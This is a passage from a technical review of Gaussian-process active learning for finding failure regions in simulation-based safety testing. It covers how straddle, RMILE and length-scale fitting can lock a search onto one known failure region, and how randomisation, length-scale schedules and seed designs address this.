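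The scenario in region B with a predicted margin of 2 metres and a σ of 0.5 has a straddle score of −1.02. Candidate A scores 0.02, and it would still rank higher if its σ fell to a millionth of a metre. Straddle therefore corrects lock-in when the surrogate assigns high uncertainty to the undiscovered region, but not when its predictions there are wrong and have low uncertainty.

With a finite pool of candidates, a search using straddle eventually runs out of scenarios that score better than the mislabelled one, as a search using entropy does, but it takes longer. In the earlier example's pool of 30,000 scenarios, about 190 rank ahead of the mislabelled scenario under entropy and about 4,900 under straddle. Straddle is slower because it measures distance from the threshold in metres, while entropy measures it in standard deviations. Where σ is 0.01 metres, a scenario half a metre from the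 threshold is 50 standard deviations away, so its entropy is almost zero, but its straddle score is still only −0.48.

The search can still find region B if a nearby result is surprising or if a new estimate of the length scale widens the interval. The blind spot also disappears if the surrogate predicts no boundary, because the highest score may then be negative and belong to any scenario.

Gotovos and colleagues report a case in which straddle did not recover. They set the threshold at 74% of the highest algae level in the lake, and the program had to estimate that level during the search. The straddle version used the highest level the surrogate predicted. It got stuck with a wrong estimate, which they attribute to the score exploring too little. Their own version for this problem instead sampled the scenario with the widest interval.

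### RMILE: growing the region known to be safe

In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) aim instead to certify that as many scenarios as possible pass, within a small budget. A scenario is certified when μ − 1.96σ is above the threshold, which means the surrogate gives it at least a 97.5% chance of passing. Their algorithm, RMILE, scores a candidate by how many scenarios simulating it should add to the certified set.

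The program can compute this without simulating anything. It can calculate σ everywhere after the next simulation in advance, because σ does not depend on the result. For each scenario on the grid, it finds which results at the candidate would raise that scenario's lower limit above the threshold, and the GP gives the probability of such a result. The sum of these probabilities is the expected size of the certified set after the simulation, and subtracting the present size gives the expected growth.

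A search that scores scenarios only by the expected growth of the certified set can stall. Zanette and colleagues take the extreme case of a GP that certifies every scenario before the search begins. Each simulation can then only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The search keeps sampling where the predicted margins are highest, because results there are least likely to remove anything, and it never tests the areas where the initial certification might be wrong.

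Their remedy is to use whichever is larger, the expected growth or γσ:

score(x) = max{expected growth, γσ(x)}

Here γ is a tiny positive number, 10⁻¹⁰ in most of the experiments. At that size, the second term doesn't affect the choice while any candidate is expected to produce noticeable growth. Once none is, the search picks the scenario with the highest σ. The program also lowers the threshold very slightly when it counts the current set, mostly to simplify the proof.

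RMILE doesn't search for places where the surrogate is confident but wrong either. If the surrogate has already certified the scenarios in region B, simulating them adds nothing to the set. When no simulation is expected to enlarge the set, the γσ term sends the search to the most uncertain scenario on the grid, which will be outside B if σ is small there.

### Lemma 4: when every scenario gets sampled

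The γσ term is there to support a proof, which the paper calls Lemma 4. It applies to a finite grid of scenarios and a program that always simulates the one with the highest score. The lemma sets two conditions:

- **A ceiling.** Once σ at a scenario is small, its score cannot exceed a limit that depends only on σ and falls to 0 as σ does.
- **A floor.** The score never drops below a limit that depends only on σ, rises with σ, and approaches 0 only when σ does.

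If both hold and the search runs forever, it samples every scenario on the grid infinitely often. Suppose instead that it samples some scenario P only finitely many times. Since the grid is finite, it must sample another scenario Q infinitely often. The σ at Q then shrinks to 0, and the ceiling forces Q's score to 0 too. The σ at P never falls below some positive value, however many samples the search takes elsewhere, so the floor keeps P's score above 0. Eventually P outranks Q, and the search has to return to P.

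The argument holds even when the surrogate is badly wrong about the margins, because the true function doesn't have to resemble a draw from the GP. The argument relies on the kernel staying the same throughout.

| Score | Has the ceiling? | Has the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No, it is ln 2 wherever μ = h | No, it can be near 0 at any σ |
| Entropy × variance | Yes | No |
| Straddle | Yes, 1.96σ | No, it falls without limit as μ moves away from h |
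| σ alone | Yes | Yes |
| RMILE | Yes | Yes, γσ |

A score that doesn't meet every condition loses the guarantee, but a search that uses it can still succeed. Bryan and colleagues' straddle searches mapped a boundary in several pieces even though straddle has no floor. The table does show where problems could arise. Entropy can keep a search at a known boundary because it has no ceiling, and straddle can permanently rule out an unvisited region because it has no floor.

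The lemma also sets no limit on how long the search can take to make a visit. Suppose the drone's testers used the larger of the straddle score and γσ. With γ at 10⁻¹⁰, the confidently mislabelled scenario would score 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If random gusts made the margin vary by 0.5 metres from run to run, a scenario exactly on the edge of A would need about 4 × 10²⁰ repeats before its score fell below that. With γ at 0.1, the mislabelled scenario would outrank candidate A straight away, but the search would use much more of its budget on uncertain areas that turn out to be safe.

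### The experiments on Himmelblau's function

Himmelblau's function has two parameters and, with its sign reversed, four peaks of equal height. Zanette and colleagues first used it to test the γσ term. They ran the search 25 times with the term and 25 without, on a grid of 30 × 30 scenarios with a threshold of −50. Each run began with three random seeds. The GP's prior mean was 0, so before any data it assigned each scenario an 82% chance of passing.

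At this threshold, the passing scenarios form three separate regions. Even if these regions filled the whole square, three random seeds would reach all three at most 22% of the time, so most runs started with at least one region unsampled. This makes the experiment a harder test of discovery than the cross-in-tray experiment, which used 50 seeds.

The version with the γσ term had a higher F1 score under both noise settings. F1 combines the share of passing scenarios that the surrogate certifies with the share of its certificates that are correct. The gap was wider when the simulator's noise had a standard deviation of 30 and the surrogate assumed 3. Raising γ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² made almost no difference. The paper does not report how many of the three regions each run found, so the improvement may come partly from mapping known regions better.

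The second experiment compared RMILE with straddle and LSE over 25 runs on a 50 × 50 grid, with the threshold lowered to −100. At that level, two of the three passing regions merge, so two regions remain. RMILE had a higher F1 score than either method, and it also outperformed them on the two-parameter sinusoid.

Straddle and LSE did worse than RMILE because they explored more. Zanette and colleagues observe that both sample more widely at the start, while RMILE enlarges the passing region it has found before it looks further away. The settings explain much of this difference. The prior mean equalled the threshold and the prior standard deviation was about 55, so an unvisited scenario far from all samples had a straddle score of 107, while a scenario already simulated once scored 14 at most. Any search with those scores will sample across the whole square before it refines anything.

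This is evidence that not all level-set scores cause lock-in. Under these settings, straddle and LSE leave a known boundary early and often, while RMILE stays close to its first discovery. If the drone's testers reversed the signs and used RMILE to enlarge the set of known failures, the search would probably use its early evaluations on region A.

The scoring rule also favoured RMILE because all three methods had to certify scenarios by RMILE's own strict standard, which rewards dense sampling inside a passing region. A search that spreads out its samples may label most scenarios correctly by their predicted margins but still certify few of them. The paper acknowledges that F1 may not be the fairest measure for the problem.

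Ishibashi and colleagues found much smaller differences between scores. They compared straddle, RMILE, expected growth without the γσ term, MELK, pure uncertainty sampling and their own new score on three noisy test functions, each with a grid of 400 scenarios and five random starting samples. No score clearly beat uncertainty sampling, even on the cross-in-tray function. Their GP's prior mean was at the threshold, which makes all of these scores favor exploration.

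### Aircraft encounters and braking in traffic

Zanette and colleagues then applied the three methods to two simulators. The first models two aircraft on a possible collision course, both following an automated avoidance policy. The policy relies on noisy measurements of relative angle and heading, and the two parameters set the amount of noise in each. The aim is to find how inaccurate the sensors can be before the policy becomes unsafe. Each sample uses 500 simulated encounters to estimate the probability p of a near collision. The margin is −ln(p/(1 − p)), with a threshold of 1, so a scenario passes when p is below about 27%.

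The search started from a single seed with no sensor noise. RMILE gradually expanded the certified region outwards from it and occasionally tested elsewhere. The paper shows the results as maps and reports no F1 scores. Extra noise presumably only makes collisions more likely, so the seed probably lies in the only passing region, and expanding from it is a good strategy in that case.

The braking experiment tested how precisely cars must control their forward and sideways acceleration to keep hard braking rare. Each simulation followed twenty vehicles for five seconds. The threshold was again 1, the seed was the scenario with perfect control, and each method was limited to 20 samples. Straddle and LSE spread their samples out, while RMILE placed more of its samples close together in the promising area. This averaged out the noise and let the surrogate certify scenarios there with more confidence.

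The two simulators show that clustered samples can be the right choice when the budget is tiny, the results are noisy and the goal is to certify some safe operating range. Neither simulator tests whether a search can find a second region. For a tester who wants to find every way the system fails, the wider sampling of straddle and LSE is more useful.

### Measuring how much a score explores

Zanette and colleagues judged exploration by looking at maps of the samples. Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, propose two numerical measures of it. One is the length of the shortest round trip that visits every sample, which they estimate to within a factor of two. The other is an entropy calculated from the distances between neighbouring samples, which is high when the samples fill the space evenly. This entropy is unrelated to the pass/fail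 entropy used as a score.

The ranking covers only scores that look for a function's maximum, so it leaves out straddle, LSE and RMILE. On nine problems with 2 to 180 parameters, the two measures of exploration largely agreed where both could be calculated. Both rose with the weight on σ in a score that adds a multiple of σ to μ. Choosing samples in batches increased exploration, and confining the search to small areas reduced it. The best performers fell between the extremes, tending towards less exploration.

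In the drone example, a round trip through 90 samples along the edge of region A is about 0.8 times the width of the square, compared with about 7.4 times for 90 random scenarios. If the search had found both regions and divided its samples between them, the trip would still be only about 2.3 times the width, assuming the regions' centres are 0.6 widths apart. A short trip therefore shows that the samples are concentrated, but not whether they are concentrated on all the boundaries or just one.

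Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning...*, track the balance between exploration and exploitation at each step. They treat closeness to the predicted boundary and σ as separate objectives, much as Booth and colleagues do, but choose from the Pareto front by a rule instead of at random. One rule starts by favouring σ and shifts towards the boundary on a fixed schedule, and another adjusts the balance according to how far the estimated failure probability has settled. Established scores did well on some test functions and poorly on others, while the adjustable rules met every accuracy target within the budget.

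### Later versions of straddle

The multiplier need not be 1.96, and its value affects where the search samples. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this on a one-parameter function with two peaks, starting from a sample on one of them. With a multiplier of 1, the search sampled only where the predicted value was close to the threshold. With a multiplier of 10, it spaced its 20 samples almost evenly, and the threshold had little effect on where they fell.

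The method instead draws a new random multiplier at each step. The multiplier averages about 1.25 but is occasionally much larger, and its chance of exceeding b is exp(−b²/2). For the drone's candidate B, with a μ of 1.5 and a σ of 1, each step has a 32% chance of ranking it above A. For the confidently mislabelled scenario, with a μ of 2 and a σ of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 4,000 per step, or 2% over 90 steps. Randomising the multiplier therefore makes it possible to select the mislabelled scenario, but a search with an ordinary budget will rarely do so.

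The paper proves that the expected labelling error shrinks towards 0 if the function is a draw from the assumed GP. In 100 runs per problem, each from one random seed, the method usually matched or beat straddle and LSE by the end. But on one five-parameter function, purely random sampling was ahead of all the adaptive methods for roughly the first 300 of 500 simulations.

Ishibashi and colleagues accept a small error so that the search stops refining the known boundary. The tester chooses a tolerance around the threshold, and a scenario's score is the smallest of the probabilities that it passes, that it fails, and that its margin lies outside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres either way, candidate A scores about 6 in 10 million, because its margin is almost certainly inside the tolerance. The mislabelled scenario in region B scores 3 in 100,000, so it outranks A, whereas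 under straddle it cannot.

The stopping rule may still end the search first. The search stops when the scores of all the candidates add up to 0.01 or less. On a grid of 400 scenarios, about 20 lie in region B, and if they all have that score, they add only 0.0006 to the total.

Two further methods address larger spaces. In *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for a confidence-based score without needing a finite grid. In *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) test their algorithm on problems with up to 1,000 parameters. The algorithm runs several small local searches at once, each with its own GP and straddle score. When a local area no longer contains a predicted boundary, it shrinks until the program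 discards it. The program then uses a second straddle score, calculated from a GP for the whole space, to choose where to start a replacement, considering only scenarios outside the existing local areas.

This prevents the program from choosing a new starting point on a boundary inside one of the local areas. If the local areas cover the edge of region A, the program can choose a confidently mislabelled scenario in B, even one with a negative score. But it chooses a new starting point only when it discards a local search. If all the local searches settle on the edge of region A, the program discards none of them and doesn't use the score for the whole space.

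## Length scales learned from misleading samples

These scores all use the surrogate's μ and σ, which both depend on the length scale ℓ. The program usually estimates ℓ from the simulations it has already run. If those simulations happen to give similar results, the estimate is too long, and σ is small even for scenarios far from any that were tested. A score that rewards uncertainty then can't do much to steer the search toward those scenarios.

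### How maximum likelihood chooses ℓ

For a GP with a prior mean of zero, the program searches for the ℓ that maximises the log-likelihood of the observed margins:

ln p(**y** | ℓ) = −½ **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** − ½ ln|K| − (n/2) ln 2π

Here n is the number of simulations, and |K| is the determinant of the similarity matrix K, which now includes any noise term. The first term penalises results that are unlikely under the kernel, such as very different margins in two very similar scenarios. The second term favours kernels that allow only a narrow range of outcomes. A long ℓ makes all the scenarios count as similar, which shrinks the determinant. This raises the likelihood if the results are also similar. The third term is the same for every ℓ.

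Two simulations are enough to show the effect. In this example, the scenarios are 0.2 apart in the drone's square, the kernel is squared exponential, the prior standard deviation is 1 metre and there is no noise.

| Margins in the two scenarios | Most likely ℓ |
|---|---|
| 1 m and 1 m | Infinite |
| 1 m and 0.5 m | 0.38 |
| 1 m and −1 m | As close to 0 as the program allows |

With two identical results, the estimate of ℓ grows without limit, even if the program also estimates the prior standard deviation. In practice, the program always limits ℓ. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) explains that the likelihood typically has several peaks, so the program needs a global search over ℓ, and that search needs bounds. When the results are nearly identical, the estimate lands on the upper bound, so a value chosen before the first simulation determines the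 surrogate's predictions.

The formula contains only the scenarios the program simulated, so a failure region between them has no effect on the estimate. There is about a one-in-three chance that all ten of the drone's random seeds pass, and if their margins are also similar, the fit will favour a long ℓ. Evenly spaced seeds can also mislead the fit. If the margin rises and falls in a regular wave and the seeds are one wavelength apart, they all return the same margin and the wave looks flat. Researchers in optimisation call such samples deceptive. *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions* quotes a warning by Jones (2001) that GP-based search "can perform poorly if the initial sample is highly deceptive".

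Many programs fit a separate ℓ for each parameter, and a parameter that hasn't affected any result so far gets a very long ℓ. This is often correct. When Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) tuned four settings of an image classifier in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, the fit correctly showed that two of them hardly mattered. But if wind speed explains all the drone's results so far, the mast's position may get a very long ℓ even though it matters. One safe flight in light wind then makes σ small for every mast position at that wind speed, including the positions inside region B.

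### One passing result at three length scales

To see the size of the effect, suppose the GP has a squared exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and the threshold h is 0. The program has run one noise-free simulation, which passed with a margin of 1. The table gives the predictions for an unvisited scenario at a distance of 0.5 from the simulated one.

| ℓ | μ | σ | Predicted probability of failure | Straddle | U |
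|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 48% | +1.91 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3% | +0.04 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.004% | −0.49 | 3.9 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows. A longer ℓ raises μ towards the observed pass and reduces σ, and both changes lower the straddle score. With ℓ at 0.2, the scenario has one of the highest scores in the square. With ℓ at 2, its score is negative, so a straddle search won't simulate it if there is a predicted boundary anywhere else.

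The scenario reaches U = 2, the usual AK-MCS stopping limit, when ℓ is about 1.06. At ℓ = 2 it therefore counts as safely classified, even though the only evidence is a passing result half the square's width away.

With these settings, one passing simulation is enough to label every scenario within about 0.47 length scales of it "safe". If that simulation is in the middle of the square, the safe region covers 3% of the square when ℓ is 0.2 and 70% when ℓ is 1. When ℓ is 2, the region covers the whole square, and the stopping rule would be met after one simulation. A real search has more seeds, but extra seeds with similar margins only reduce the surrogate's uncertainty further. Testers can check how much a "safe" label depends on ℓ by halving ℓ and recalculating U, which needs no new simulations.

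### When ℓ is too short

If ℓ is too short, the search wastes simulations on the boundary it has already found, because each one reduces the surrogate's uncertainty along only a short stretch of it. Candidate B's straddle score is 0.46, so a straddle search keeps sampling the edge of region A until σ has fallen below about 0.23 metres all along it. This takes roughly 6 evenly spaced samples if ℓ is 0.1 and 60 if ℓ is 0.01. With five parameters, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface, so each halving of ℓ multiplies the number of samples by 16.

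Far from the samples, the predictions return to the prior mean, so a short ℓ encourages exploration if that mean equals the threshold. But programs often estimate the prior mean from the results, which usually puts it on the passing side of the threshold because most scenarios pass. With a prior mean of 2.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 1, every scenario far from the samples has a U of 2.5 and a straddle score of −0.54. The whole unexplored space then looks safe without any evidence from nearby, and the search stays at region A. An ℓ that is too short can therefore cause lock-in, as can one that is too long.

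Tu and colleagues come closest to testing the length scale directly on an autonomous system. Their program rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, then refits ℓ after every 50 simulations. Without the rescaling, a single fixed ℓ would have to suit both a speed that varies by 10 metres per second and a road curvature that varies by 0.004. When they switched off both the rescaling and the refitting, the surrogate could label only 0.04% of the scenario space with enough confidence.

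Switching off only the refitting reduced the share of failing scenarios that the surrogate identified from 58.9% to 48.6%. Tu and colleagues warn that the fit can adapt too closely to a small first batch, so their program uses its first 200 simulations only to explore. Skipping that phase reduced the share to 52.1%. Results varied a good deal between runs, by nearly 9 percentage points in the version without the first phase, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. The experiment shows that fitting ℓ and spreading out the early samples both help to find failing scenarios, but it didn't count separate failure regions, so the gain could have come from drawing known regions more accurately.

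### Why further samples may not correct the estimate

The extra data from an adaptive sampler may not correct a bad estimate of ℓ, because the samples are unrepresentative. Once the sampler has found region A, it samples along the region's edge, where the margin is 0, so the measured margins are all close to 0. The scenarios along the edge differ a lot but their margins hardly differ, which again favours a long ℓ. After 90 such samples, the original ten seeds have much less influence on the fit.

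One simulation inside region B could correct the estimate of ℓ. A failure where the surrogate predicted a comfortable pass would be so improbable under a long ℓ that the next estimate would have to be much shorter, unless the program attributed the failure to simulator noise. But the search will only choose a scenario there if ℓ is already short enough to leave the surrogate's prediction uncertain, so the estimate stays too long.

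Berkenkamp and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the GP. Most common kernels are stationary, so the similarity of two scenarios depends only on how far apart they are, not on where they lie. Functions drawn from such a GP tend to vary at about the same rate everywhere, so samples from one small area are enough to estimate ℓ for the whole space. They illustrate the problem with a function that is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains its maximum. The search samples the straight part, and the estimated length scales become much longer than the true one, even though the initial settings favoured short ones. The surrogate's 95% interval then misses the bump entirely.

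The drone may well have this kind of margin. Wind pushes it off course gradually, so the margin changes smoothly around region A. A planner flaw can switch on abruptly, so region B may have steep sides. No single ℓ suits both. A value learned at A makes B's surroundings look safe, and one short enough for B leaves the surrogate uncertain almost everywhere else. The deep GP in the airfoil study relaxes the assumption of a single length scale by stretching some parts of the space, but it can learn where to stretch only from existing samples.

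### What happens in optimisation

The clearest mathematical results come from optimisation, where the aim is to find the lowest value of a function. A common score there is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best one so far, counting results that don't beat it as 0:

EI(x) = E[max(f_best − f(x), 0)]

Bull proved that a search using this score may never find the minimum if it estimates the GP's parameters by maximum likelihood. The proof builds a function that defeats the search:

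1. Most of the function is flat at 0, but it rises smoothly to a plateau of height 1 in an area that the seeds will probably miss.
2. The search finds the value 0. It may sample the plateau a few times, but results there are worse than the best so far, and the score eventually always prefers gaps in the flat part.
3. Some patch of the plateau therefore never gets a sample. Bull adds a pit there that goes down to −1.
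4. The search gets exactly the same results as it would without the pit, so it makes the same choices and never finds it.

The chance of failure can be made as close to 100% as desired. The theorem covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential does.

The problem in this theorem comes from the estimate of the prior variance s². The length scale ℓ isn't the cause, because the proof lets it take any value between fixed bounds. Maximum likelihood sets s² to **y**ᵀR⁻¹**y**/n, where R is the matrix of correlations and **y** now holds the margins minus the estimated mean. For a function smooth enough for the kernel, the numerator can't exceed a fixed bound, however many simulations the program runs. The estimated s therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the estimated uncertainty keeps shrinking even at points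 the program has never simulated.

This part also applies to boundary search, because U and straddle both use σ. If the estimated s falls from 1 metre to 0.2 metres, the σ of candidate B also falls to 0.2, while its predicted margin stays at 1.5 metres if the simulator has no noise. Its straddle score drops from +0.46 to −1.11 and its U rises from 1.5 to 7.5, although nobody has simulated anything near it. A shrinking s also undermines Zanette and colleagues' guarantee that RMILE eventually samples every scenario, because the proof needs σ at an unsampled scenario to stay above some positive value.

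The theorem itself doesn't apply to failure search. It concerns expected improvement on a function designed to defeat it, over an unlimited number of simulations, and Bull notes that a GP would almost never produce a function with perfectly flat stretches. The example is not entirely unrealistic, though, because pass/fail testing does produce some nearly flat margins, such as the plateau function. An optimiser may also stop once it has found one of several equally low points, whereas the drone's testers need to find both failure regions. A proof that an optimiser converges is therefore little help in predicting how many regions a search will find. In practice the two scores can give similar results. When Tu and colleagues replaced straddle with expected improvement, the surrogate identified 50.7% of the failing scenarios instead of 58.9%. They suspect the gap was small because the failure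 regions were small, so even the worst failures lay close to a boundary.

Bull offers two remedies. One is to leave out the division by n when estimating the variance, which stops the estimate from shrinking to 0 and restores convergence. The other is to make a small share of the choices at random, by giving each choice a fixed probability, often 10% or 1%, of being random. This also works for boundary search because random choices don't depend on the surrogate. Over 90 simulations, the drone's testers have a 36% chance of randomly choosing at least one scenario in region B at a 10% rate, and about a 4% chance at a 1% rate.

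A search can also get stuck near one point when the kernel's parameters are fixed rather than fitted. In *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, Yarotsky (2011) studied a one-parameter search with a fixed squared exponential kernel. The search began at the minimum of a smooth function. It tried −0.63, 0.77, 0.23 and −0.1, then 0.0036, and its tenth sample was within 10⁻⁴³ of the first. Functions modelled with this kernel are so smooth that an endless series of exact results from one tiny area would determine them everywhere, so σ falls towards 0 even far from the samples. In principle, refining the edge of region A could by itself remove the surrogate's uncertainty about region B.

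Ordinary simulations are unlikely to reach that extreme. Yarotsky needed 300 decimal digits of precision to calculate the first ten steps, and acknowledges that realistic budgets may be too small for the effect to matter, but still recommends a rougher kernel such as Matérn. Tu and colleagues use one, but the choice made little difference in their comparison. With Matérn kernels, the surrogate identified 58.9% of failing scenarios, and 5.9% of its "pass" labels were wrong. With squared exponential kernels, the figures were 62.6% and 7.8%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

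### Averaging over length scales

One response to an unreliable estimate is to use many values of ℓ at once. Benassi, Bect and Vazquez (2011) propose this in *Robust Gaussian Process-Based Global Optimization Using a Fully Bayesian Expected Improvement Criterion*. They warn that using the single most likely value can give "very disappointing results" when the samples contain too little information. Their program calculates the score for each plausible ℓ and weights it by the probability of that ℓ given the results:

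averaged score(x) = ∫ score(x; ℓ) p(ℓ | **y**) dℓ

In the three-row example, equal weights would give the unvisited scenario a 17% chance of failure and a straddle score of +0.49, so the search might well simulate it. But the weights come from the same samples as the maximum likelihood estimate. If misleading seeds put 90% of the weight on ℓ = 2, 9% on ℓ = 1 and 1% on ℓ = 0.2, the chance of failure is 0.8% and the averaged straddle score is −0.42. That chance is far higher than the 0.004% from ℓ = 2 alone, but the search still won't simulate the scenario.

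The experiments support the idea only partly. Benassi and colleagues report that averaging made the search more robust, with an average loss similar to that of the standard method. In a follow-up paper, *Bayesian optimization using sequential Monte Carlo*, Benassi, Bect and Vazquez (2011) ran 100 searches on each of two test functions, with two and six variables. The averaging method finished with better results on both. However, its rival used fixed, good parameter values learned from a large dataset, so it was never exposed to a bad estimate. The rival was also limited to a fixed list of candidates, and the paper attributes its early stall on the two-variable function to this limit. The averaging method's advantage may therefore come more from its better supply of candidates than from averaging.

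Berkenkamp and colleagues tested averaging on their line-and-bump function, a much harder case. Over ten random starts, the averaging method overestimated ℓ by a factor of about two and got stuck at a local maximum. The weights had concentrated on long length scales because the samples came from the straight part of the function. Averaging protects a search when the samples contain little information about ℓ, but much less when they strongly favor the wrong value.

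### Shrinking ℓ on a schedule

Berkenkamp and colleagues instead make ℓ shorter as the search goes on, whatever the samples suggest:

ℓₜ = ℓ₀ / g(t)

Here ℓ₀ is the starting value, t is the number of simulations and g(t) grows slowly without limit. As ℓ falls, σ rises in the unvisited areas and the search returns to exploring. The program also widens the confidence intervals over time, in case the function being modelled varies more than the starting settings allow. It can still fit ℓ to the data, then either cap the fitted value at the scheduled one or divide it by g(t). The cap first shortens the length scales of parameters that appeared irrelevant in the fit. That wastes simulations if those parameters really don't matter, but it would help if the mast's position had wrongly appeared irrelevant.

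The method is proven to eventually approach the best value, even if the right ℓ is unknown. On the line-and-bump function, it eventually came close to the maximum, almost as quickly as a search given the true ℓ from the start. On the image classifier, every method did well, so the extra exploration did not help.

The number of simulations this takes depends on how wrong the estimate was. In the three-row example, cutting ℓ from 2 to 1 makes the straddle score positive, and a schedule that divides ℓ by the natural logarithm of t does this by the eighth simulation. But if region B were so narrow that ℓ had to fall to 0.1, the same schedule would need about 485 million simulations. A faster schedule also has a drawback. With a squared exponential kernel, halving ℓ multiplies the maximum amount that could be left to learn by 2 for each parameter, or by 32 with five parameters.

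The guarantee applies to optimisation, and shrinking ℓ alone would not extend it to a boundary search. As ℓ approaches 0, the prediction for every unvisited scenario returns to the prior mean and standard deviation. If that mean is on the safe side of the threshold by more than 1.96 standard deviations, straddle still gives region B a negative score. A boundary search would also need intervals that widen over time, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, or a prior mean closer to the threshold.

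The practical version also decides how fast to shrink ℓ by estimating regret, the total shortfall of the results from the best possible value, which has no obvious equivalent in a boundary search. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) has the same difficulty. It keeps several length scales, adds shorter ones over time and drops those that have led to low values on average. An optimiser can take high values as a sign that a length scale is working, but the drone's testers couldn't use margins near 0 in the same way, because such a margin might come from an important new boundary or from the hundredth sample on an old one. They would need another measure of success, such as how often a length scale's predictions turned out wrong.

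One criticism of fast schedules, that the search never stops exploring, matters less in testing. Berkenkamp and colleagues also ran a version of an earlier method that shortens ℓ whenever the next sample would be too predictable. It found good values quickly but never stopped exploring, which counts as a failure when every poor result adds to the regret. A simulated crash is no worse for testers than a simulated success, so they may prefer a search that keeps exploring until the budget runs out.

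### Separate length scales for separate areas

A third approach uses a separate ℓ for each local search. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 trust-region method fits each search's GP only to samples inside or just outside that search's area. A steep boundary can then have a short ℓ and a gentle one a long ℓ, without either distorting the other. The local length scales also determine the shape of each area, which extends further in directions where the margin changes slowly. The local GPs label the scenarios inside these areas, and a GP for the whole space labels the rest.

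Ngo and colleagues compared the method with random sampling, ordinary straddle and a neural-network method on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, repeating each search ten times. Averaged over the whole search, its F1 score was the highest on six of the eight problems. Ordinary straddle scored highest on a 124-parameter vehicle design problem. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The local GPs improved the results, especially with many parameters. Choosing new areas at random instead of by score made the results much worse on the problems with the most parameters.

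These findings support using local length scales to trace boundaries, but F1 doesn't measure how many separate regions a search has found. The experiments also shifted the results so that the GP's prior mean matched the threshold, which encourages exploration even if ℓ is poorly chosen.

The GP for the whole space, which still helps decide where new local searches start, must use the same length scales everywhere. If samples around region A have made them too long, this GP can wrongly predict that region B is safe. A local GP with a shorter ℓ could correct that prediction, but B has no local GP until the program decides to start a search there.

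## Starting samples: a highway motion planner with two failure clusters

The fitted length scale is only as reliable as the results behind it, and the first of those results come from the seeds. The seeds also determine which failure regions the search can refine when its adaptive phase starts. If a region fills a share v of the scenario space, the chance that n independent random seeds all miss it is

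(1 − v)ⁿ

For two separate regions of equal size, the chance of hitting both is 1 − 2(1 − v)ⁿ + (1 − 2v)ⁿ. Each of the drone's regions fills 5% of the square, which gives the following chances. The last column shows how many simulations remain from a budget of 100.

| Random seeds | Hit neither region | Hit exactly one | Hit both | Simulations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% | 95 |
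| 10 | 35% | 50% | 15% | 90 |
| 20 | 12% | 47% | 40% | 80 |
| 40 | 1% | 23% | 76% | 60 |
| 72 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 28 |

Adding seeds always lowers the chance that the testers find nothing. Up to about 13 seeds, it also raises the chance that they find exactly one region, which can lead to lock-in. The chance of hitting every region falls as the number of regions grows. If the drone had four regions of 5% each, 20 seeds would hit all four only 15% of the time.

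Spreading the seeds evenly improves these odds. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) divides each of d parameters into M equal segments and puts one seed at the centre of every resulting cell, which takes Mᵈ seeds. In the drone's square, a 5 × 5 grid misses a disc covering 5% of the area for about 3% of the disc's possible positions, while 25 random seeds miss it 28% of the time. A 6 × 6 grid always hits it. With five parameters, guaranteeing a hit on a ball-shaped region that fills 5% of the space takes 243 seeds.

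Latin hypercube designs need fewer seeds because they spread them over each parameter separately. *mlr3mbo* (2026), a software package for surrogate-guided optimisation, describes these designs as cutting each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are seeds and putting exactly one seed in each interval. If the drone's failures depended on wind speed alone, 20 such seeds would always hit any failing band at least a tenth of the range wide. Twenty random seeds would miss a band of that width 12% of the time.

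The guarantee doesn't cover combinations of parameters. Suppose a failure region fills a quarter of the wind range and a quarter of the mast range, and its edges line up with the intervals. Five of the 20 seeds then have a wind speed in the failure range and five have a mast position in it, but in 19% of designs no seed has both. Random seeds miss the region 28% of the time, so the improvement is modest.

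### Why the first find persists

When the seeds hit only region A, the predicted margin usually crosses the threshold only there, so a search that favours scenarios near the threshold keeps sampling around A. The prediction that the rest of the space is safe still depends on the same few seeds, because the search runs no new simulations there.

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give a small example in which this lasts forever. They study active learning, in which a program chooses which items a person should label to train a classifier. Their items lie on a line in four groups:

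- The far-left group holds 45% of the items, all negative.
- The second group holds 5%, all positive.
- The third group, near the middle, holds 5% and changes from negative to positive halfway along.
- The far-right group holds 45%, all positive.

The classifier can use only one cut-off, and it classifies everything to the right as positive. A few randomly chosen starting items will probably all come from the two big groups, so the first cut-off falls midway between them, inside the third group. The program then selects the item nearest the cut-off for labelling, and that item and every later one it selects are in the third group. Its final error rate is 5%, because it classifies the whole second group as negative. A cut-off to the left of the second group would have an error rate of only 2.5%. Even unlimited labels would not correct the mistake, because the program never selects items from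 the second group.

Dasgupta and Hsu attribute this to sampling bias. The program chooses its training data based on its current estimates, so the data soon stop resembling the whole population. The example is harsher than the drone's case because a classifier with a single cut-off cannot label every group correctly. A Gaussian process can represent two separate failure regions, but it still needs a result from the second one.

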